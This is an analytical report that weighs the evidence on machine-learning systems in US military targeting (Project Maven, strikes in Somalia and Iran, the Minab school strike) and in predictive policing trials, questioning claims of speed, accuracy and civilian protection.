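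Bateman and Manson describe an attempt to adapt Maven's models so that drones could recognise Chinese warships. In the summer of 2025, the developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the models could sometimes identify a Chinese destroyer. But sea spray on a camera lens could make a model lose track of a ship, and engineers struggled to install the models on drones from many manufacturers.

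### Twenty people and two thousand

The most frequently quoted evidence for Maven concerns staff numbers. The cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Army regards as the most efficient in American history, had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco reports that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps matched that cell's performance with about 20 people using Maven Smart System. Whitworth later said they had matched and even exceeded it, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

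This is a hundredfold reduction in staff, which would be a large gain even if the figure is only roughly right. But neither account defines "performance". If it means targets processed per hour, it leaves out how many of them were correct. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets under conditions it chose. The corps also had satellites, networks and computers that were twenty years newer, and its 20 people would have had most of those improvements without any machine learning. Probasco's account draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who developed the system, so it is well informed but not an independent test.

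One user told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Nobody has reported his accuracy at either speed. If 90% of his approvals were correct in both cases, he would approve three wrong targets an hour without Maven and eight with it. If his accuracy fell to 80% as he sped up, he would approve 16 wrong targets an hour with Maven.

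Army leaders aimed higher still, wanting firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, with each decision to choose or dismiss a target counted. Probasco described this as a hope in 2024, but by 2026 Airwars was citing Whitworth for the claim that Maven could already do it. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision.

### How much one screen explains

Maven Smart System gave artillery staff direct access to satellite data they had found hard to get, marked possible targets in the pictures, and passed requests for approval along the chain of command. Only the marking of targets depends on machine learning.

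Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven from its start, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 3% of their time on analysis because "97 percent of the time was just to get the damn data together", as quoted by CSIS. If that were literally true, software that gathered all the data instantly would make analysts 33 times faster without recognising any objects, and software that cut the gathering time by 90% would make them about eight times faster. A perfect recognition model that replaced all of the analysis but left the gathering unchanged would save only 3% of their time.

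Cukor was speaking in an interview, not reporting a measurement. Some of what he called gathering data may also have been searching video for things worth plotting, which a detection model does speed up. Still, others describe the same bottleneck. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff had previously worked across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

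The early months of the war in Ukraine come closest to separating the value of image recognition from the value of combining data. In February 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps sent staff to Europe to help find Russian forces. The detection models did badly at first because their developers had not prepared them for snow or tanks, and companies retrained them overnight on images of the column advancing on Kyiv. Manson told Hendrix that the models still weren't good enough, but that American officers could argue internally that Maven Smart System was "really, really helpful". If the platform was valuable while its recognition was poor, much of its value must have come from combining data.

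An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. GZERO Media (2026) likewise reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The official did not give a baseline for the tenfold increase. If the baseline was the old collection of separate systems, the increase includes the effect of putting everything on one screen.

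The Army could measure how much machine learning adds at its next exercise by having three equally skilled teams look for the same hidden vehicles. One team would use the old separate systems, the second would use Maven Smart System with the detection models switched off, and the third would use the full system. The gain from machine learning would be the difference in speed and accuracy between the second and third teams.

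### How errors accumulate

Better recognition also has a limited effect on targeting because it improves only one of the judgements a strike depends on. Staff have to recognise the vehicle, connect it with an armed group, and confirm that it is still in the same place with no civilians nearby. Errors compound across these steps, as they do in the strikes on homes in Gaza. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right 73% of the time.

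If engineers raised the accuracy of recognition to 99% and nothing else changed, the whole chain would be right 80% of the time. It would be right 49% of the time with recognition at 60%, as in the 2024 figures, and 68% of the time with recognition at the human analysts' 84%. These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent. The chain could be right 90% of the time if all the errors fell on the same difficult cases, such as vehicles under trees, and 70% of the time if they never overlapped.

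People can also catch each other's mistakes if they examine the evidence independently. Manson counted six points in the targeting process where a human took part before Maven Smart System. By 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing the human at three of these points, and the human was becoming a supervisor at another. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

### The case for the system and the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

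Defenders of Maven argue that it can make targeting more careful as well as faster. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people still validate the labels and have more time for the cases that matter. Probasco points out that the manual process Maven replaced was also full of opportunities for error. In one fatal error in Afghanistan in 2001, the battery died in a device that American troops were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, the coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. A system that passed coordinates automatically from the map to the weapon might have prevented this, even without image recognition.

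The platform's map also outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. A model that detects people whom observers have missed could in principle prevent failures to notice civilians, the most common error in the Pentagon's casualty files. Bot Mutiny quotes a Palantir spokesperson who told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". These benefits are plausible, but none of the defenders gives figures for civilian harm with and without the system.

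They also say that Maven Smart System makes it easier to hold people to account, because it tags every piece of data so investigators can trace what happened. A strike in Iraq on the night of 2 February 2024 tested this claim. That night, American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify the targets.

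One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. In late 2024 the military said it was "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians, and in July 2025 a Defense Department report confirmed the death of one man, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. An Air Force general had sent the family a letter of condolence in January 2025.

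When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, Central Command first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The second statement undermines the first, because Central Command cannot rule out AI in this strike if it cannot tell which strikes used the models. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

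Even if the models marked the car, they may have labelled it correctly. The fatal error could have been failing to see a man beside it, or deciding that the car mattered. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent in *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. Without records of when AI was used, nobody can calculate an error rate for strikes that relied on Maven, including the much larger number that American forces have since carried out against Iran.

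### Somalia before and after December 2017

Airwars had no data on individual strikes, so it tried comparing the two years before Maven's models arrived in Somalia with the two years after. According to Manson, the models arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airfield where American special forces were stationed. Airwars counted alleged American strikes and reported civilian deaths in each period. The table gives these counts and the rates they imply. Airwars published the counts with The Intercept in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny reproduces them.

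| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the extra strikes and 19 from the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but this could be due to chance. A difference that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

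The counts are uncertain. An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 that the US military had confirmed or that two or more credible sources had reported. The new comparison has 104 deaths in four of those years, so it must include reports with weaker sourcing, unless Airwars has revised its records. The military has confirmed only five deaths in the whole campaign. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and the change of researchers partway through the later period could have affected how many deaths were discovered.

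A bigger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so the military no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, commanders could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, where before the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* adds that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically".

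Looser rules would probably produce both more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the table. This could happen without any fault in a model. In a 2018 strike, during the later period, a task force killed a woman and a child whom it had mistaken for a man. Pulitzer Center (2023) attributes their deaths to flawed intelligence, people misreading what they saw, and the loosened rules.

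The task forces in Somalia may also have made little use of Maven. According to Manson's account in Hendrix, analysts there found the flickering labels distracting and quickly stopped using the models. The Maven team then sent someone to work alongside them and adjust the display. A model later detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, which won over some sceptics, but Manson says the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that". The models could not have raised or lowered the number of deaths while analysts weren't using them.

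Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The figures support this, although the change in the rules could be hiding a modest benefit. They do not show that Maven increased harm, and Shabibi does not claim that they do. Airwars could test the effect of the rules by splitting its records for the earlier period at March 2017, when the rules were loosened. If the share of strikes that harmed civilians had already risen by December, before the models arrived, the looser rules would explain the increase better than the models would.

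## The 2026 strikes on Iran and the Minab school

American forces used Maven Smart System on a far larger scale in Iran. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before the system existed. On the first morning, missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. Commentators have attributed both the pace of the strikes and the destruction of the school to AI, but the evidence for each claim is weaker than much of the coverage suggests.

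### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The comparison probably comes from an NGA official who told Manson that computer vision had produced a tenfold gain. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, repeats the agency's baseline of fewer than 100 targets a day but gives no date or operation for it. If that figure describes an ordinary day in a small campaign, it is a poor guide to what the same forces could have done on the first day of a large war.

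The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a better comparison. According to TechYes' *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, the first day of strikes on Iran was nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq. That implies somewhat more than 500 targets in 2003, when the military did not have Maven. Some of the increase must be due to 23 years of improvements in aircraft, missiles and networks.

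The pace after the first day also suggests that software was not the main limit. The daily figures below come from US Central Command updates reported by The Jerusalem Post (2026). The average uses the White House's total of 13,000 targets, cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

| Period | Targets struck by US forces per day |
|---|---|
| First day | 900 (more than 1,000 in other official statements) |
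| Second day | 300 |
| Third day | 500 |
| Average over the first 38 days | about 340 |

Central Command had the same software on the second day as on the first, yet the pace of strikes fell by two thirds. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains that American forces began with a long-standing list of targets, then probably held back scarce long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack, which involved more than 100 aircraft, followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. Small Wars Journal attributes the later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop targets, of which Maven could speed up only the last.

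The version of Maven with language models could reportedly supply 5,000 usable targets a day. American forces struck only about 7% of that number on an average day. Manson herself told Hendrix that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

Maven may still have saved a great deal of work. Planners added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and someone had to match each target with a weapon and a unit to fire it. The gain could be measured by comparing staff hours per target with and without the system, but the Pentagon has not published those figures. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

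### What officials said language models contributed

The NGA official who credited language models with a fivefold gain in speed was describing the system in general, not a measured result from Iran. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the agency, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, draft courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

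The US military used Anthropic's model Claude during the campaign, but accounts of its role conflict. The Washington Post, as relayed by Hvylya, reported that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

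These accounts are compatible if the software mostly selected and ranked entries from lists that people had built up over years. Such a program can rank entries quickly and sensibly and still pass on a wrong label, because it does not check the labels.

### The strike on the school

At about 11:20 a.m., at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Teachers had heard about strikes on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026) estimates that the attack killed 157 to 168 people and has identified 157 by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported a toll of 168, which a local prosecutor revised to 156 in April. Many American reports use an early Iranian figure of 175.

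Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The missile is unlikely to have strayed, because the American target file listed the school building itself as a military target.

The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Times also found that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field marked out and the walls painted blue and pink. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters found that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and was tagged in a local business listing.

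The target record was therefore about ten years out of date. It came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, and officers at Central Command used it to set the coordinates. One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database, The Decoder reports. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

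The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Preliminary findings that the United States was responsible reached the press within two weeks, and investigators sent their report to Central Command in April, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the strike on the school "correlated with a US strike", but he did not accept responsibility and called the site an active Revolutionary Guard base. AP (2026) found that the school was still inside the base's outer compound, though fenced off. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, which did not make them or their school a lawful target. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September a spokesperson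 said the case was still under investigation.

### A wrong label, an old record or too little time

No public evidence shows that a model mistook the school for a military building, though one could have. The military label was already in the DIA's records. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. Klare writes that the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's role in the strike "unclear". Even if he is right about the list, the software would have repeated a human mistake.

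The evidence that a human record was outdated is much stronger, because different officials told several news organisations this and satellite images are consistent with it. The same kind of error has happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used old maps and mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site.

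Haste may explain why nobody caught the error at the final stage. In September Bloomberg reported on the unreleased investigation, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg as reporting that staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and that some at Central Command expected the system to flag outdated intelligence. It did not flag the school. The officials listed overreliance on AI, old intelligence, old images and staff cuts as causes, so Erfan's headline overstates the findings by blaming only AI.

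This is the best evidence that AI played a role in the strike. It concerns people's trust in the software, not a recognition error, and rests on anonymous accounts of a report that is not public. Haste cannot explain why the record stayed wrong through several reviews between 2019 and 2026, and more time on 28 February would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a newer picture.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms could already flag old data and prompt further checks. If so, the failure lay in how the military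 set up the system.

Investigators could narrow this down with Maven's logs. They would need to know when the school entered the strike list, whether the software changed the school's ranking, and how long each officer spent on the file.

### Simple checks against the known facts

If a process gets faster but the checking does not, errors in its input data pass through. Several simple checks could have exposed this error, and the public facts are enough to test each one roughly.

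| Check | What it would probably have found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the image on file | An image reportedly seven years old | Would flag many other targets too |
| Comparison with a new satellite image | New walls, separate entrances, a playground | Someone has to look |
| Public map or web search | The school's business listing and website | Listings can be missing, misplaced or faked |
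| Search of other intelligence databases | The analyst's 2019 note | The databases were not connected |
| No-strike list of protected sites | Probably nothing | The list was itself out of date |

The age of the image is the easiest to check, but the rule should specify the date the image was taken. A rule based on the date of the last review might not have flagged the school, because staff had reviewed the building several times. If the image was from 2019, as reported, it should have shown the playground, which was visible in earlier pictures. In that case, the file contained a picture that contradicted its label for the building, and nobody acted on it.

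The number of false alarms would depend on how many other records were old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so an age limit could flag a large part of a list. Suppose it flagged 400 of 1,000 targets and an analyst needed half an hour to check each against a new image. The checks would take 200 hours, or one day for 25 analysts, which is a small amount of work for a campaign that planners had prepared for months.

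A search of public maps would produce a shorter list of conflicts for people to examine. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automating this search with services such as Google Maps. An enemy could register a barracks as a school, so people should examine each match before removing the target. A language model could read the school's website and summarise the conflict, but a program that looked for the word "school" near the coordinates would probably have been enough here.

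These checks look good partly because everyone now knows what they needed to find. The military could test them more fairly by applying each one to a few hundred random entries from the target database and having analysts examine new images of every site. That would give each check's miss rate and false alarm rate, and the share of records that are wrong. The military could also run Maven's new function on the same entries to see what it adds to a date rule and a map search.

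### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

A competing explanation for the missed error is that the Pentagon had cut most of the staff whose job was to look for civilians. In 2022 it began a programme to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders cut civilian-protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 across the department. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

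These teams had helped compile no-strike lists, reported where civilians were concentrated, and suggested smaller weapons, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the lists.

A full team might still have missed the error. Bryant also said that the no-strike list was known to be out of date while he worked there, and the school had already been missing from the target database for years when the programme began. But ten people reviewing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, which is feasible over several months, whereas one person could not have examined them all closely. The cuts therefore made the error less likely to be caught, and would have done so even if Central Command had used no AI.

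*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with the 2021 Kabul strike and a 2015 American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan. All three came after failures in the institution that chose the targets, and blaming the software can draw attention away from those failures.

### Whether human approval is enough

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon says publicly that people make the decisions and AI helps them. In March, Cooper said AI tools sift through data so leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes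 AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

Both the witnesses and Cooper may be right. If officers approved the school as a target, they did so using a file that listed it as a military building. A second or third officer reading the same file would probably have approved it too. Approval works as a check only when the approving officer has other evidence, such as a recent image, and enough time to examine it.

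American doctrine already includes such a step, called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting.

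## Crime forecasts and police risk lists in the United States

Police departments in the United States also use models to choose which places and people to watch, by forecasting where crimes will happen and who will commit or suffer them. The police usually find out what happened, because victims report burglaries and hospitals report gunshot wounds whether or not a model flagged the place or person. Researchers can therefore compare models, analysts and simple rules on the same outcomes, which the public record rarely allows for military targeting. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* recounts that in 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop forecasting models.

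### How patrols shape the crime data

Crime records are still an incomplete standard for checking forecasts. A 2019 report by the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Other offences, such as drug dealing, are recorded mostly when an officer sees them, so the records partly reflect where officers go.

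Training a forecast on arrest records can create a feedback loop. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but the first gets 60% of the patrols and so produces about 60% of the drug arrests. A model trained on those arrests will rate the first neighbourhood as riskier. If the department responds by sending 80% of its patrols there, about 80% of the next month's arrests will come from there too, and the forecast will look accurate. Burglary and car theft are less exposed to this problem because the record usually begins with a call from the victim.

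The direction of the bias can vary from city to city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated forecasting systems in Baltimore and found that they sometimes sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, which earlier studies had not found.

### An algorithm against crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared an algorithm with crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two districts of Kent, England. Each day the algorithm and an analyst separately predicted where crime would occur. Each could mark 20 boxes per shift, 150 metres on a side. The Los Angeles analysts relied mainly on maps of recent crimes, and the Kent analyst on places where known repeat offenders lived and spent time.

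The algorithm came from earthquake research, where it predicts aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate λ in a box at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-run rate, and each past crime, at time tᵢ, adds a risk that fades with time. θ and ω, which the program estimates from the past year's crimes, set how large the added risk is and how fast it fades. The formula is short compared with a random forest.

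The researchers first measured accuracy without the effects of patrols. In Kent, officers never saw the forecasts. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method on the days when officers were using the other method's map. They also scored a plain count, which would have chosen the boxes with the most crimes in the previous seven days. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. Lift here is that share divided by the share of land the boxes covered.

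| | Analyst | Seven-day count | Algorithm | Algorithm's lift | Algorithm ÷ seven-day count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 2.1% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Maidstone, Kent | 6.8% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 85 | 1.6 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 4.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 56 | 1.9 |

The algorithm captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts. Its lift was far higher in Kent than in Los Angeles, probably because the Kent districts are about ten times larger and include a lot of countryside with little crime. But its gain over the seven-day count was nearly the same in all three places. The analysts did not beat the count by more than chance could explain, although they spent up to four hours a day on their maps. Automating the work would have saved that time even without a gain in accuracy.

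But a seven-day count is a weak simple rule, because it ignores most of the year of data the algorithm used. The algorithm mostly marked places with persistent crime. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes stayed the same from one day to the next, and 62% were still marked a month later. A count over the whole year would probably have picked many of the same boxes. An earlier foot-patrol experiment in Philadelphia ranked places in a similar way, using three years of crimes and giving recent years more weight. Mohler and colleagues did not report how such a count would have done in their trial, but they cite a study of homicides in which a related model predicted better than maps of long-term hot spots. They also cite a comparison in which one standard way of smoothing past crimes into a map did 1.7 to 1.8 times as well as other hot-spot maps, so a department could get a similar gain from a better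 map.

### Whether better forecasts reduced crime

The field trial covered 510 days in the three Los Angeles divisions. Officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random each day, and did not know there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. The estimated effect with the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

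The 7.4% is measured against an estimate of how much crime there would have been with no patrols in the boxes. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, wrongly describes it as an improvement on patrols directed by analysts. The no-patrol estimate depends on how crime varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes, and those minutes were not assigned at random. Officers visited the boxes between calls, so a quiet day could have produced both less crime and more patrol time.

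The published totals allow a more direct comparison of days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. Foothill had 5.6 crimes a day with either map, North Hollywood had 8.7 with the algorithm's and 8.9 with the analyst's, and Southwest had 8.4 with either. These rates are approximate because the totals may omit some shifts. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to detect a benefit of a few per cent, so it does not show whether the algorithm's better boxes prevented more crime than the analysts' boxes did.

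Five of the paper's seven authors had ties to PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts. Two had founded it and three sat on its advisory board. The other two authors worked for the police forces in the trial. The accuracy results are more credible because the trial used random assignment and the paper reported the less flattering seven-day comparison, but independent replication would be more useful than usual because of these ties.

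In an experiment by RAND Corporation researchers in Shreveport, Louisiana, police who used a model to identify high-risk blocks did not reduce property crime compared with police who used ordinary hot-spot maps. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* describes the trial, and a later paper, *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), summarises it. The researchers could not tell whether the idea was wrong, the trial was too small, or some districts had not carried out the programme properly. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the record of a workshop, still lists randomised trials among the research that could validate such models.

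### The forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, also sold forecasts to the police in Plainfield. The department hardly ever used the forecasts to direct patrols, so they could not have prevented the crimes they predicted. The Markup compared 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018 with reported crimes. It counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the predicted area during the predicted shift.

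Only 0.6% of the software's forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault were correct, and only 0.1% of its burglary forecasts were. The news site's article, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), judged the software slightly more accurate than throwing darts at a map.

These precision figures mean little without a base rate, because serious crimes are rare in any one box during any one shift. In Southwest Los Angeles, where the algorithm did more than twice as well as the analyst, about one crime occurred for every hundred boxes it marked.

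The Markup did not calculate how often randomly chosen boxes would have been right, but a rough estimate is possible. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 470 boxes of the size used in the check. There were 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, so a random box would have contained one during about 0.05% of 12-hour shifts. The forecasts for these crimes were right about 11 times as often. For burglary, a random box would have been right about 0.04% of the time, and the forecasts were right only two or three times as often. The comparison with darts is therefore fair for burglary but not for robbery and assault. Both figures rest on few crimes, however (20 robberies and assaults and eight burglaries).

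A lift of 11 may still be no better than police would get by patrolling the usual trouble spots. In Seattle, half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks, so a list of those blocks would also have had a lift of 11. But researchers identified the blocks after the crimes had happened, so that figure overstates how well such a list would predict crime. Testing this in Plainfield would require marking the same number of boxes using only the previous year's crimes and scoring them in the same way. Elgin, Illinois, stopped using the software, and its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

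### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people whom a model rated at high risk of gun violence. The first version used only two inputs: the number of homicide victims who had earlier been arrested with the person, and the number who had earlier been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. The model gave more weight to recent arrests, and police staff reviewed the results and changed some names. A clerk with the arrest files could have made both counts by hand, so the list was closer to a simple rule than its reputation suggests.

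Saunders and colleagues followed everyone for a year. The last column compares each group's homicide rate with that of Chicago's 2.7 million residents.

| Group | People | Homicide victims within a year | Rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% | 47 |
| Others with at least one link to a victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% | 24 |
| Others with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% | 2 |
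| Whole city | about 2.7 million | 405 | 0.015% | 1 |

The list's lift of 47 is high, but having any link to a homicide victim already gives a lift of 24. The difference is based on three deaths and could easily be due to chance. The list also missed more than 99% of the people killed that year.

People on the list were no less likely than similar people who were not on it to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That ratio is based on only nine arrests in the listed group. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. Commanders had received little guidance on what else to do with it, and nobody mentioned it in more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed. Fortune (2016) reported that John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed poor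 implementation more than the idea of prediction.

The extra arrests can also distort measures of accuracy. If a model's developers count an arrest for a shooting as a correct prediction, and the police arrest people partly because they are on the list, using the list makes the model look more accurate. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure includes arrests, it may overstate the model's accuracy.

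### Predicting who will be shot

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* by predicting who would be shot. Fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest, but Illinois requires hospitals to report gunshot injuries, so the records include nearly all victims regardless of where police patrol.

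The researchers first applied a simple filter, keeping only people with at least one arrest, or at least two reports of being a crime victim, in the previous 50 months. This left 327,181 people for the final test, 0.9% of whom were shot within the next 18 months, compared with 0.16% of all Chicagoans. They then trained a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It used 1,411 inputs covering each person's arrests, times as a victim, demographics and contacts. The researchers tested the model on a later period than the one it was trained on, which guards against leakage, the use of information that would not have been available at the time of prediction. An influential earlier study of Chicago had this flaw because it used arrest links that did not yet exist at that time.

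Of the 500 people the model ranked highest, 83 (16.6%) were shot. That is 106 times the rate for the city and 19 times the rate for the filtered group. The multiple over the city is more than twice what the NSA's random forest achieved in its top 100, but the populations and outcomes are too different for a direct comparison.

Heller and colleagues also tested simpler methods using lists of the same length, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons available. The table covers lists of 4,244 people, which they chose to match the number of shooting victims in the city during the test period.

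| Method | Victims on the list | Precision | Lift over the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random residents | about 7 | 0.16% | 1 |
| Machine learning, demographics and location only | 338 | 8.0% | 51 |
| Linear regression, 10 inputs | 419 | 9.9% | 63 |
| Linear regression, all inputs | 443 | 10.4% | 66 |
| Machine learning, own arrests only | 446 | 10.5% | 67 |
| Machine learning, 10 inputs | 464 | 10.9% | 70 |
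| Machine learning, all inputs | 486 | 11.5% | 73 |

With the same data, machine learning found 10% more victims than linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs. It found 16% more than a regression with only ten inputs. Finding the extra 67 victims could justify the added complexity if a programme might save some of them, but nearly all the predictive power comes from information that a short formula can use.

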